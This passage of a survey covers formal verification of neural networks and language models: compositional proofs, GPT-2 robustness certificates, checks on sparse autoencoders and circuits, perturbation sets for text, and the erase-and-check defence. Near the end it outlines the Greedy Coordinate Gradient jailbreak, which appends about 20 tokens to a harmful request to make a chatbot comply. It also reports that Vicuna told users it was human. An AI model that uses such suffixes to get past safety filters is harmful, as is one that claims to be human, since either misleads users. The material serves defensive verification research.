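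Verifying a network in pieces also saves memory, because no step has to hold the whole network. *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* (Duong, Shriver and colleagues, 2025) introduced CoVeNN, which applies assume-guarantee reasoning, a technique from ordinary program verification. The verifier proves that the first piece sends every allowed input into some set S. It then assumes only that the next piece's inputs lie in S and proves the required property from there.

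The quality of such a proof depends on S. Suppose the verifier splits the sum-and-difference example between its two layers. If S is the box in which y₁ and y₂ each lie in [−2, 2], the final bound is again [−4, 4]. If S also records that |y₁| + |y₂| is at most 2, the bound becomes [−2, 2], which is exact. Composition reduces the memory needed, but a long chain of pieces accumulates error unless each S keeps the correlations that later pieces depend on.

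### Certificates for GPT-2

Zhang and colleagues applied their method to two pretrained versions of GPT-2, with 124 million and 355 million parameters. Their main aim was to check claims about individual attention heads, but they also tested the smaller model's next-token predictions. Both models use standard layer normalisation, unlike most transformers in earlier verification work.

The method represents sets as constrained polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes by allowing products and powers of the unknowns. When a query entry equals a key entry, the method therefore stores their product exactly, as a square that can't be negative.

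The constraints are equations that the unknowns must satisfy. For example, suppose three attention weights lie in [0.5, 0.7], [0.3, 0.5] and [0.2, 0.4]. From these ranges alone, the first two weights could both be 0.5. But the weights must sum to 1. Since the first is at least 0.5 and the third is at least 0.2, the second can't exceed 0.3, so the first is always the largest.

To certify that a head keeps giving its largest weight to the same token, the method can skip softmax because softmax preserves the order of the scores. It subtracts that token's score from another token's score and bounds the difference. For instance, if the difference is −1 + 0.3e + 0.5e², it is at most −0.2, so the other token's score always stays lower. In the first block, this calculation uses only analytical bounds.

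For later blocks, the method uses what Zhang and colleagues call a Jacobian connector. A Jacobian is a table of how fast each output of a function changes with each input. The connector computes one Jacobian for all the preceding blocks together, at the original input x₀. If f is the function these blocks compute, J is its Jacobian and δ is the change to the input, then f(x₀ + δ) is approximately f(x₀) + Jδ, and an added error term has to cover the difference. All tokens share the same unknowns, so related changes can still cancel in the next attention layer, and the number of unknowns doesn't grow with depth. A prompt of eight tokens has 8 × 768 = 6,144 input numbers, each with its own column in J. The method keeps the 128 columns with the largest effects and moves the others into the error term. On the four-block transformer mentioned above, the connector raised the share of certified cases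 in the third block from 12.5% to 95%.

The table gives the results for both models. A change of size ε means every number in every token's embedding can move by up to ε. The "no counterexample found" column gives the share of cases in which neither random sampling nor a targeted attack found a counterexample, which is an upper limit on the share a sound method could certify.

| Claim | ε | Certified | No counterexample found | Error term |
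|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first block: most-attended token unchanged | 0.001 | 70.2% | 72.7% | analytical |
| GPT-2, second block: same claim | 0.001 | 47.9% | 78.1% | sampled |
| GPT-2, third block: same claim | 0.001 | 27.1% | 62.5% | sampled |
| GPT-2 medium, second block: same claim | 0.0005 | 41.1% | 90.9% | sampled |
| GPT-2 medium, second block: same claim | 0.001 | 13.5% | 83.1% | sampled |
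| GPT-2: most probable next token unchanged | 0.0005 | 98% | 100% | sampled |
| GPT-2: most probable next token unchanged | 0.001 | 92% | 96% | sampled |
| GPT-2: most probable next token unchanged | 0.002 | 40% | 90% | sampled |

Each attention percentage is a share of the combinations of a head and a position, taken from only five prompts for the first two blocks of GPT-2, one for the third and three for GPT-2 medium. The next-token percentages come from 50 prompts. For comparison, CROWN certified 43.5% of cases in the first block of GPT-2 and 0.2% in the second.

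A next-token check took about 20 seconds per prompt. For the second block of GPT-2, the paper gives 22 seconds per prompt in its main comparison and about 220 seconds in a later breakdown. GPT-2 medium took about 2,700 seconds, or 45 minutes.

A next-token certificate covers one prompt and one token of the reply. By the paper's calibration, changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are only 3 to 7% of the size needed to reach the nearest other token, so the certified region contains no other wording of the prompt.

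The certificates that use a sampled error term are also weaker than proofs. In one dimension, the error of a straight-line approximation is at most ε times the largest change in slope within the region. For x² near x = 1, with ε = 0.1, the slope changes by at most 0.2, so the error is at most 0.02. Finding a tight limit on the largest slope change is not feasible for a stack of transformer blocks, so Zhang and colleagues computed the slopes at 30 points in the region, took the largest change, added an allowance for variation between the points and applied a safety factor.

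Next-token prediction requires another estimate because GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens, and finding slopes for all of them would take too much computation. The method applies the connector to the 20 most probable tokens. For the rest, it uses 20 sampled perturbations and a safety factor to estimate how far the model's final vector can change. It then checks that no other token could become more probable than the top one.

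With the original safety factor of 1.5, the method certified two cases in which the attack then changed the predicted token. Zhang and colleagues raised the factor to 2.0, which removed both violations and cut the certified share at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%.

The largest value among sampled points can be smaller than the true maximum. Doubling it makes an underestimate less likely, but no theorem guarantees that the true value is less than twice the sampled one. An analytical bound holds at every point in the region, including unsampled ones. Finding no violations with a factor of 2.0 is also weak evidence, because the researchers chose that factor after seeing the failures and then included the same cases in their reported results. Even 50 new prompts without a violation would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence, and that rate would include only failures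 that the attack can find.

Zhang and colleagues nevertheless call all their certificates sound. They argue that a proven upper bound on the error always exists and that their sampled estimate is far below it. But a sound error term must be at least as large as the true error, and an estimate below a loose upper bound may not be.

Their proven bound relies on Lipschitz constants, which limit how much a function's output can change relative to a change in its input. The constants of successive blocks multiply, and *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) objects to such bounds partly because their overestimates compound across layers. For the four-block transformer at ε = 0.005, the bound on the error was 1.15 after one block, 10.7 after two and 125 after three, while the sampled estimate after three blocks was 0.061. Allowing for an error of 125 would make the certificates useless,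 so this bound can't practically replace the sampled estimates.

Some of the published figures are also hard to reconcile with soundness. One test in the first block of GPT-2 checked whether a chosen token keeps at least a fifth of a head's attention. At ε = 0.001, the method certified this property in 95.4% of cases, but the property survived the attack in only 89.0%. At ε = 0.005, the figures were 85.4% and 44.8%. The paper reports that the attack broke the property in cases the method had certified. A valid proof would rule this out, so either the calculation contains an error or the two tests did not check the same condition. The first-block results in the table do not have this problem, but the discrepancy is a reason to wait for an independent check of the software.

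Others are also working on language models of this size or larger. In *ZonoGPT* (2026), Duong, Le and Nguyen aim to develop an abstract domain for large GPT models, meaning a family of sets that a verifier can compute with efficiently. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) also uses zonotopes in its work on verifying language models at scale.

### The remaining distance in size

How large a model verification can reach depends on how strict a proof is required. According to Zhang and colleagues, an earlier polynomial-zonotope verifier by Ladner, Mhadhbi and Althoff (2025) handled transformers with up to ten blocks but far fewer than a million parameters. Verification with sampled error terms now reaches next-token prediction in a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, and the second of 24 blocks in one with 355 million. With analytical error terms, the GPT-2 results extend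 only to attention in the first block.

Even the 124-million-parameter model is small. *StructZO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning with limited memory, includes experiments on a model with 30 billion parameters, which is about 240 times as large. GPT-3 is about 1,400 times as large as the 124-million-parameter model. OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish the parameter counts of their current models, so outsiders cannot calculate exactly how much larger those are.

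## Proofs about parts of a language model

A developer who cannot verify a whole language model may still be able to verify part of it. The attention-head certificates of Zhang and colleagues are one example. To prove something about a part, the developer does not have to propagate bounds through every block. But the proof covers only what that part does, and a separate argument has to connect the part to the model's replies.

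Most of this work studies parts defined in mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out which computations a trained network performs. A sparse autoencoder is an added network that rebuilds a model's internal numbers at one layer from a long list of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often label them. A transcoder uses the same kind of list to imitate the output of one of the model's layers. A circuit is a subset of the network's own components that researchers believe produces a particular behaviour.

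### Checking a stand-in against the model

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders only approximate the model, so a feature label describes the approximation and applies to the model only as far as the two agree. Developers usually check this agreement on ordinary text. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tobias Ladner and Matthias Althoff instead bound the disagreement over a whole set of inputs.

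The first experiments showed that small changes to a model's internal numbers can alter which sparse autoencoder features are strongest. One test used a sparse autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 2B and a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment. At the word "culture", four of the eight strongest features concerned biology. Replacing one earlier word with a synonym, such as "someone" with "somebody", shifts the internal numbers slightly. An attack numerically searched the region spanned by such shifts and found a point where all four biology features had dropped out of the top eight. Because the search was numerical, this point need not correspond to any real sentence.

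Ladner and Althoff build a network to bound the disagreement. It runs the model's layer and its transcoder on the same input and subtracts one output from the other. For a sparse autoencoder, the network subtracts the reconstruction from the original numbers. They then use a verifier to try to prove that no entry of the difference exceeds a limit δ for any input in the set.

The verifier uses zonotopes, which track how both outputs depend on the same input, so the terms the outputs share cancel in the subtraction. Bounding each output separately would lose this cancellation and give looser bounds, which is known as the dependency problem.

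GPT-2 has 768 internal numbers per token, while its sparse autoencoders and transcoders have 24,576 features. A zonotope over all the features would take a lot of memory. But each autoencoder or transcoder has only one non-linear layer, between two linear ones, so the verifier can bound that layer and merge the linear steps into a single 768-by-768 matrix. A typical check took 1.4 minutes per sentence and block on a laptop.

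Ladner and Althoff use synonyms to define the permitted inputs. For each word, they take the convex hull of its synonyms' embeddings, which is the smallest region that contains all of them and the line segment between any two of its points. If there are two synonyms, the hull is the line segment joining their embeddings. A permitted input consists of one point from each word's hull. Albarghouthi describes drawing a box around the synonyms' embeddings instead.

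Pushing this set through several blocks makes it too wide to be useful, so for the deeper layers Ladner and Althoff ran paraphrases through the model, recorded the internal numbers at one chosen word, and took the smallest box containing them. The certificate covers the whole box, but no proof shows that the box contains everything the synonym hulls can produce. Running the model and the stand-in on the recorded paraphrases would give the exact difference for those paraphrases without a verifier, but the proof also covers the points between them.

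On GPT-2, they certified a δ below 1 for the sparse autoencoder at layer 1. Paraphrasing can change the model's own numbers by a similar amount. The certified limit rose in later layers. Loose bounds were not the only cause, because the largest difference an attack could find also rose. Transcoders generally did worse. The method handles one layer at a time, so it also produced bounds for four larger models, with up to 2.6 billion parameters, but these bounds were looser.

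Ladner and Althoff then retrained GPT-2's layer-6 sparse autoencoder with a penalty on the size of the difference set. This cut the certified limit by about 90% and the average number of active features from 74 to 14. The median limit was still about 50, and the limit exceeded 870 for a quarter of the test sentences, while the widest side of the input box typically extended only 0.7 from its centre. Retraining also made the stand-in less accurate close to the original sentence. When each internal number could move by at most 0.01, the median limit rose from 11 to 30.

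The same calculation shows which features must stay active. The verifier computes the lowest and highest value of every feature over the box. A feature from the original top 20 is certain to remain there if fewer than 20 others can reach its lowest value. Only two or three of the 20 passed this test, even after retraining. Ladner and Althoff attribute the low number to GPT-2, which changes its predicted next token for 21% of one-word paraphrases. This explanation is plausible but probably incomplete, because the test also compares one feature's lowest value with the highest values of others, and these may never occur together.

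A user can conclude very little about the whole model's replies from such a certificate. If δ were small, an auditor could rely on the features to reproduce one layer's numbers across the box, but δ is too large for most of GPT-2. Even a small δ would not show that the labels are correct or, as Ladner and Althoff point out, that the stand-in has a feature for every unsafe concept.

Guarantees about average text are easier to obtain. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, replaced one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how well the patched model predicted randomly sampled text. From this they calculated an upper limit, at a stated confidence level, on the original model's average prediction loss. The limit was informative for GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B, but only in the sense that it was lower than the loss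 from guessing uniformly among all tokens.

In Llama-3-8B, later layers were easier to certify, the opposite of the trend Ladner and Althoff found. The two results are compatible because a stand-in can work well on average text and still be very inaccurate at the worst point of a small region.

### Joining the blocks

Ladner and Althoff propose joining layer certificates by assume-guarantee reasoning to support a claim about the whole model, as CoVeNN does for other networks. Each block would get an input box, with the first box containing the synonym set. The verifier would prove that every input in a block's box produces an output in the next block's box. All the layer certificates would then apply to every permitted input.

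The boxes are still too small for this. At layer 6 of GPT-2, for example, they are about a fifth of the necessary size. Ladner and Althoff suggest using more computation to tighten the outputs, enlarging the boxes, and retraining blocks of the model to make them more robust. Enlarging the boxes could greatly loosen the certified limits. In a separate test at layer 6 that let every internal number move by the same amount, raising that amount from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the median certified limit from 95 to about 18,000, even with retrained sparse autoencoders.

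*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) combines the blocks by adding up errors instead of fitting boxes together. It replaces each block with one that differs from it by at most ε. Later blocks can magnify this error by at most the product of their Lipschitz constants, so the total error is at most the sum of the magnified errors. Andric proved this theorem in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

The theorem was much stronger than the numbers Andric put into it. Andric measured ε on only a handful of prompts, so the measurements don't cover other text. The replacements were copies of the original weights, so ε reflected only numerical differences between two programs. For five blocks of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the bounds on the Lipschitz constants ranged from 160,000 to 600,000. If all 22 blocks had a constant of 100,000, the theorem would allow an error in the first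 block to grow by a factor of 10¹⁰⁵. The largest error Andric observed was about 2. Users therefore get a reproducible record of tests but no useful guarantee for new prompts.

### Circuits that match the network over a region

Researchers often find circuits by deleting components one at a time and checking on sample inputs that the output stays close to the original. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced the sample check with a proof. They feed the same input to the full network and the candidate circuit, and a verifier tries to prove that the two scores for the correct class differ by at most δ for every input in a region. The search deletes a component only if this proof succeeds.

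The result also depends on what replaces the deleted components. Researchers often set them to 0, a value the full network may never produce. Hadad and colleagues therefore added a second guarantee, which covers any values the full network could give the deleted components over a chosen region.

Deleting components one at a time can also leave unnecessary ones behind. Suppose a network computes x₂ ⊕ x₁ ⊕ x₁, where each x is 0 or 1 and ⊕ gives 1 when its two inputs differ. The two copies of x₁ cancel, so the output is always x₂. Deleting only one copy makes the output wrong when x₁ is 1, but deleting both keeps it correct. Hadad and colleagues proved that the search avoids this problem if adding components can never invalidate a circuit. They also gave conditions under which their two guarantees together ensure this property.

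They tested four small image networks. On the largest, which has 72 filters (pattern detectors) and classifies CIFAR-10 photographs, the sample-based search took 0.2 seconds and kept 16 filters on average, while the proof-based search took about 50 minutes and kept 19. The verifier could confirm all the proof-based circuits over the whole region, as their construction guarantees, but only 46.5% of the sample-based ones, and as few as 9.5% of those on another task.

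A user can replace one of these image networks with its circuit on inputs in the region and expect the score to change by at most δ. The experiments included no language models, so for those they suggest only that a circuit found on sample prompts may fail on nearby inputs.

### Exact circuits for a fixed list of prompts

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, verified circuits in language models by choosing very narrow tasks. In one, the model only has to choose between a single and a double closing quotation mark, and the proof ignores every other token. Somani proved four properties:

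- The circuit agrees with a simple reference program on every listed prompt.
- Irrelevant changes to the prompt do not affect its answer.
- Every connection in the circuit matters for at least one prompt.
- The answer survives small changes to the final internal numbers.

The first proofs covered a model with about 8,000 parameters and 128 inputs per task. Somani had to change the model to make proofs possible at the size of GPT-2. He trained a variant with simpler attention and activation functions, then removed layer normalisation with little loss in prediction quality. He also replaced an attention head with a short program that selects tokens by explicit rules, and tuned only the weights that carry this head's output.

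The resulting circuit has three connections, and all four properties hold on a list of 1,280 prompts. The proof took 67 seconds. Without a final normalisation step, checking robustness needs only simple arithmetic. Let m be the correct mark's lead over the other mark, and let D be the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights. Changing every internal number by up to ε reduces the lead by at most εD, so the correct mark stays ahead while ε is below m/D. The smallest value of m/D on the list was 0.015.

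Somani acknowledges that running the circuit on all 1,280 prompts would be enough to check its answers. The proof also covers the continuous changes, but it does not extend to prompts outside the list, where the solver found a counterexample.

The model also has another way to do the task. Before the final tuning, Somani disabled both attention heads in the circuit selected at that stage, and the full model still chose correctly on 1,256 prompts. The proof therefore shows that the verified circuit can do the task on the listed prompts, but it does not show that the model relies on that circuit or that the original model works the same way.

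The circuit for a similar task, choosing the right closing bracket, was harder to isolate. A smaller circuit got 255 of 256 new prompts right. The only circuit that made no mistakes on new prompts included all 144 attention heads, so it hardly simplified the model.

### Shorter proofs through understanding

Somani simplified the model to make a proof possible. An earlier interpretability paper, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), kept its models as trained and used an explanation of how they work to shorten the proofs. The team trained 151 transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and about 8,300 parameters. The proofs give a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ (about 17 million) possible inputs.

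Trying every input takes about 2⁴⁷ arithmetic operations and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A shorter proof uses the model's structure. Gross and colleagues showed that the model must answer correctly on a sequence of four different numbers if it does so on certain simpler sequences, which contain only the largest number, the last number and at most one other. Checking the simpler sequences takes about 2²⁵ operations, four million times fewer, and proves that the accuracy is at least 95.3%.

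Even shorter proofs use an explanation of what the attention head does. Its attention weight rises about 3.4-fold each time a number increases by 1, and it copies the numbers it attends to. The proof replaces parts of the model with this description and assumes the worst case for whatever the description leaves out. This proof takes about 2²¹ operations, but the proven accuracy falls to 70%.

Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of building a proof and found that those that used more understanding of the model tended to be shorter. They counted an explanation as showing more understanding if it left fewer numbers unspecified. Among proofs of similar length, a more accurate explanation tended to give a tighter bound. This evidence comes from one toy task, but later work applied the idea to others. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) used the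 length and tightness of proofs to compare rival explanations of the same networks. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) gave a formal proof of how a ReLU layer helps compute sums that wrap around, as on a clock.

Small unexplained errors limit how short such proofs can become. When Gross and colleagues approximated several weight matrices separately and assumed the worst combination of errors, the error bound was orders of magnitude above the true error, which made the accuracy guarantee useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why these errors don't build up in practice. If so, understanding a large model's main mechanisms would not be enough to prove much about it.

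The proofs for these toy models guarantee a minimum accuracy for the whole model over every possible input, which the layer and circuit certificates do not. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that this approach and that of Hadad and colleagues still work only on small models, because the proofs are hard to scale to modern transformers.

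## Defining which changes to a text are allowed

Every robustness proof needs a perturbation set, the set of changed inputs that the proof must cover. For text, sets that contain many real sentences are hard to describe mathematically, and the sets that verifiers handle most easily contain few.

### Balls around embeddings

Shi and colleagues used the simplest set, a ball of radius ε around each word's embedding, and so did DeepT. Researchers often measure distance by the largest change to any one number in the embedding. Bound propagation can start directly from such a set. But a ball keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it can't represent an inserted or deleted word. Nearby embeddings also don't always have similar meanings. Words that occur in similar contexts tend to have similar embeddings, so "good" may be closer to "bad" than to some of its synonyms.

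Balls small enough to verify often contain no other word. Zhang and colleagues certified GPT-2 on balls whose radius is only 3 to 7% of the distance between the two closest tokens in BERT-tiny, a small transformer with a vocabulary of 30,522 tokens. Those two tokens are 0.030 apart. A typical BERT-tiny token is 0.106 from its nearest neighbour, and the same balls reach only 1 to 2% of that distance. The certificates therefore protect against someone who can alter the embeddings directly, but not against someone who types a different word, although GPT-2's embeddings may be spaced differently from BERT-tiny's.

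The choice of set can also change what a proof reveals. In the same paper, two attention heads of BERT-tiny looked equally stable under a ball of size 0.002. When Zhang and colleagues instead used a region spanned by five paraphrases of a sentence, one head provably kept its largest weight on the same token in 43 to 57% of cases, depending on the sentence, and the other in 0 to 57%. With only three groups of paraphrases, this is weak evidence about the heads, but it shows that the ball was a very limited test.

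A developer can also move related words closer together instead of enlarging the ball. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) trained an embedding layer to place related words near each other, froze it, and trained text classifiers on top. For each sentence, they searched for the largest radius ε at which a zonotope verifier could prove that the label stays the same. They compared ε with δ, the largest distance from any word in the sentence to one of its listed substitutes. If δ is no larger than ε, the proof covers every combination of those substitutions.

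One of their tasks was to predict from US census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. After the embedding training, "male" and "female" were only 0.0003 apart. The certificates covered the gendered substitutions in every test sentence for a model with eight transformer blocks, but in 20% of them for a model with ten, although both models had a test accuracy of 88%. A three-block classifier of toxic comments reached 75%.

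Much of this success comes from the embeddings. When two words have nearly the same embedding, a model built on top can hardly distinguish them. That is the aim for gendered words in this task, but merging ordinary synonyms this way would erase small differences in meaning. The substitutes were the 50 nearest neighbours of "male" and "female" in the trained embedding space, so the training partly determined which words the certificate had to cover. A model can still treat men and women differently through other census entries, such as occupation.

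### Synonym sets and their hulls

A synonym set gives each word a fixed list of permitted replacements. People can read and correct the list, which they can't do with a ball. The set misses every rewording that changes a sentence's length or word order, and a replacement that works in one context may fail in another. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, give the example of replacing "good" with "best", which can change whether one sentence implies another.

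If each of 20 words has five options, counting the original, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible sentences. A computer that ran the classifier a million times per second would need about three years to try them all, and one more word would raise that to 15 years. Without synonym lists, the count is far higher. Chen and colleagues estimate that a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different sequences of 20 tokens.

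Convex hulls, which Ladner and Althoff used to check stand-ins for GPT-2's layers, cover all the synonym combinations at once. If a word's five options have embeddings e₁, …, e₅, their hull contains every weighted average λ₁e₁ + … + λ₅e₅ whose weights are at least 0 and sum to 1. This includes the options themselves, since one weight can be 1 and the others 0. With one hull for each of the 20 positions, 100 embeddings describe a set that includes all 5²⁰ sentences.

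Linear relaxation suits this set well. Its final lower bound on the margin is a constant plus one linear term for each word's embedding. A linear function over a hull always has its minimum at a corner, and each corner is the embedding of a real option. The verifier can therefore evaluate each word's term at the five options, keep the lowest value and add the 20 results to the constant. These 100 evaluations give the exact minimum of the linear bound over all 95 trillion sentences.

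The hull also adds spurious points that correspond to no word, such as the midpoint between "film" and "movie". A model can be wrong at such a point even if it is right about every real sentence. Suppose two synonyms have the one-number embeddings 0 and 1, and the model's margin at x is |x − 0.5| − 0.3. The margin is 0.2 for both words but −0.3 halfway between them. Running the model on the two words shows that the label is safe, but no sound verifier can prove this over the hull, because it is false there.

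A box adds many more spurious points than a hull. If two synonyms have embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), their hull is the line segment between them, while the smallest box around them is the whole unit square. The corner (0, 1) might be the embedding of an unrelated word. In GPT-2, the hull of five options extends in at most four independent directions, but their box can extend in all 768. A zonotope can follow the hull's directions more closely than a box, but it must be symmetric about its centre, so even in two dimensions the smallest zonotope around a triangle has twice the triangle's area.

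Boxes were still popular because interval bound propagation can use them with little computation. In their survey, Casadio and colleagues list several systems that proved robustness to word substitution this way, for models of around 100,000 parameters. Most also used the interval bounds during training to keep the bounds tight.

### Insertions, deletions and other edits

Typing errors and rewrites often change a text's length, which neither balls nor synonym sets allow. In *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN*, Zhang, Albarghouthi and D’Antoni (2024) address this with ARC-Tran, a verifier that lets the user define the allowed edits as short rules. Each rule specifies which pieces of text it applies to, what may replace them, and how many times it may be used. For example, one rule could delete "to" or "the", and another could replace "movie" with "film" or "movies", each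 at most once. For the text "to the movie", these rules permit nine versions, including "the film" and "to movies".

The format can also express insertions and swaps, but not free paraphrase, because no short list of rules generates all the ways to say the same thing. Limiting how often the rules can be used keeps the set of sentences manageable. For example, if each word in a 20-word sentence has four alternatives and at most two words may change, there are 1 + 80 + 3,040 = 3,121 possible sentences, compared with about 95 trillion without the limit.

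ARC-Tran extends ARC, an earlier method for recurrent networks. ARC groups all edited versions that have reached the same point in the text after using the same edits. For each group, it keeps one interval box containing the network's possible states. The amount of computation therefore depends on the number of groups, which is much smaller than the number of edited versions.

Deletions complicate the verification of transformers because a transformer adds a list of numbers representing a token's position to the token's embedding. Deleting "to" from "to the" moves "the" from position 2 to position 1, so a verifier that reuses the original sum for "the" analyses the wrong input. ARC-Tran stores the embedding and the position numbers separately, then adds the numbers for the token's position after the edit.

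Second, attention uses all the earlier tokens, but ARC keeps only the latest state. ARC-Tran solves this by computing attention as a running average. Let f be the weighted average of the values so far, and g the logarithm of the sum of the exponentiated scores so far. A new token with score s and value v receives the weight w = 1/(1 + exp(g − s)), and the average becomes (1 − w)f + wv. If two tokens both have score 0 and their values are 2 and 6, then f starts at 2, w is ½ and the new average is 4, as with softmax. Each step needs only f and g from the previous one, so a one-layer transformer becomes a recurrent network that ARC can handle.

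The experiments used film reviews from SST and allowed only word duplications and synonym substitutions, with up to two of each. The model had one attention layer with two heads and no layer normalisation. After ordinary training it classified 80% of the reviews correctly, but ARC-Tran could certify only 9% as robust. Trying every permitted edit showed that 63% were in fact robust. Training on the verifier's bounds raised the certified share to 65% and the robust share to 73%, with an accuracy of 79%. The gap between the two shares therefore fell from 54 percentage points to 8. This comparison was possible only because the sets of permitted edits were small enough to check exhaustively, which also makes a proof unnecessary.

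### Boxes around paraphrases

Casadio and colleagues worked with whole sentences instead of words. They used a sentence encoder, a transformer that turns a text of any length into one embedding, so that paraphrases of different lengths become points in the same space. For each sentence they generated variants by adding typing errors, changing words or rephrasing it with a language model. They then rotated the space to align its axes with the directions in which the variants' embeddings varied most, and drew the smallest box around them. A convex hull would have fitted more closely, but the time needed to construct one for p points in m dimensions can grow as p raised to the power m/2, and most verifiers accept boxes.

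A small classifier then labels the embedding, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives the same label everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the encoder. The guarantee applies to a new paraphrase only if its embedding lies inside the box, which can be checked only by running the encoder on the paraphrase.

Casadio and colleagues call the underlying difficulty the embedding gap. The encoder maps every sentence to a point, but most points don't correspond to any sentence, so a verified region may contain almost no sentences that a person could write. The encoder can also place sentences with different meanings close together, so a region meant for one kind of question may also contain questions of another kind.

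They measured the first problem on two tasks that a chatbot might need to handle safely. In one, a classifier has to recognise when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, because some laws require chatbots to answer truthfully. In the other, it has to recognise medical questions, which a chatbot may have to decline. A language model did poorly when simply told to follow these rules. Vicuna, a chatbot with 13 billion parameters, told users at least five times that it was human.

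The researchers built regions around 3,400 questions about identity and 989 medical questions. They generated 144,500 variants of the identity questions and 11,209 variants of the medical questions, and counted how many fell inside at least one region. The table compares this with the share of regions that the incomplete verifier ERAN could verify for classifiers without robust training.

| Task | Region | Variants inside | Regions proved |
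|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Small cube, ε = 0.005 | 2.0% | 88.7% |
| Identity | Larger cube, ε = 0.05 | 38.5% | 0% |
| Identity | Box around word-level edits | 47.7% | 1.8% |
| Identity | One box for the whole class | 50.9% | 0% |
| Medical | Small cube, ε = 0.005 | 0.1% | 97.9% |
| Medical | Larger cube, ε = 0.05 | 28.5% | 5.0% |
| Medical | Box around rephrased sentences | 28.7% | 50.1% |
| Medical | One box for the whole class | 37.1% | 0% |

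The small cubes around medical questions had the highest proof rate in the table but contained only 10 of the 11,209 variants, so the proof rate alone would have been misleading. The boxes around rephrased medical questions contained about as many variants as the larger cubes, yet ERAN could prove ten times as many of them, so the shape of a region matters as well as its size.

A better verifier and better training both helped. Marabou, a complete verifier, verified 62% of the rephrasing boxes for medical questions and 12% of the word-edit boxes for identity questions. Training the classifier on the worst points an attack could find inside the boxes raised these shares to 82% and 45%. Adding the rephrased sentences to the training data, by contrast, lowered the share for medical questions to 38%.

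None of these figures measures the share of real sentences that have a guarantee. The count of variants includes those in boxes that the verifier failed to prove. If 48% of the variants lie in some box and 45% of the boxes have proofs, the share of variants in proven boxes could be anywhere from almost 0 to 48%. The variants also came from the same original questions as the boxes, and largely from the same editing programs, so questions written by new users might fall inside the boxes less often.

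The second problem, sentences with the wrong meaning, starts when the variants are generated. Asked to rephrase a question about whether the chatbot is human, Vicuna produced "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" Casadio and colleagues asked two people to check a sample of variants. They judged that 20% and 24% of Vicuna's versions of identity questions no longer belonged to the right class. They often disagreed about individual sentences, so even human judgment is an uncertain standard. Automatic checks could not replace it, and a filter based on embedding similarity kept between 67% and 82% of Vicuna's versions, depending on the encoder.

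A verifier can therefore prove correctly that every point in a box gets the label "identity question", even if the box contains a sentence that is not one. Casadio and colleagues propose reporting an embedding error with the proofs. This error is the share of regions that contain at least one known sentence from another class. A wrong label does little harm if it triggers a statement that the chatbot is a machine, but it could let a dangerous request through if it marks the request as safe to answer, so the paper recommends verifying only the class that the filter must catch.

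The same group turned this work into safeNLP, a set of problems used in VNN-COMP. Ladner and colleagues describe the benchmark as covering both tasks, with boxes around variants made by character edits, word edits and Vicuna. The organisers draw 1,080 boxes at random, and a verifier has 20 seconds to prove that every point in a box gets the positive label. Each embedding has 30 numbers, and each classifier has one hidden layer of 128 ReLUs and two outputs, for a total of about 4,200 parameters. Although the problems come from text, the verifier doesn't receive any sentences or a transformer. Solving them shows that a tool handles small ReLU networks well, but it is little evidence that the tool can verify language models.

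### Erasing added text

People who attack chatbots rarely limit themselves to synonyms. One well-known attack, Greedy Coordinate Gradient, appends about 20 seemingly meaningless tokens to a harmful request, searching for a combination that makes the model comply. The added string can contain any tokens in any order, so no small region of embedding space contains all the possible strings. The natural perturbation set therefore consists of every prompt formed by appending a string α of at most d tokens to the original prompt P.

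*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduced erase-and-check, a procedure that covers this entire set without analysing the model's internals. It uses a safety filter that labels text as harmful or safe. The procedure runs the filter on the full prompt, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on up to d. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

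The guarantee follows directly. If an attacker adds l tokens to P, and l is at most d, then one of the versions has exactly those l tokens removed and is equal to P. A filter that detects P on its own will therefore detect it again. For a set of harmful prompts, this gives

detection rate of erase-and-check on P + α ≥ detection rate of the filter on P,

for every string α of up to d tokens. Researchers can calculate the certified rate by running the filter on ordinary harmful prompts, without generating a single attack.

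Kumar and colleagues tried two filters on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, a chatbot instructed to classify prompts, detected 92%. DistilBERT, a much smaller model that they trained for the purpose, detected all 120 requests held back for testing. Erase-and-check has these same certified rates, whereas the DistilBERT filter on its own missed every attacked prompt once the added string had 12 tokens.

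The number of filter runs depends on where the attacker may add tokens. For a prompt of 40 tokens and d = 20, checking for a string added at the end takes 21 runs. Checking for a string inserted anywhere takes 611, one for the full prompt and one for each block of up to 20 neighbouring tokens. If the attacker can scatter the 20 tokens throughout the prompt, the filter must be run for every subset of up to 20 tokens, which takes about 600 billion runs. Kumar and colleagues therefore stopped at six scattered tokens, for which DistilBERT took 28 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.3 seconds for inserted blocks of up to 30 tokens.

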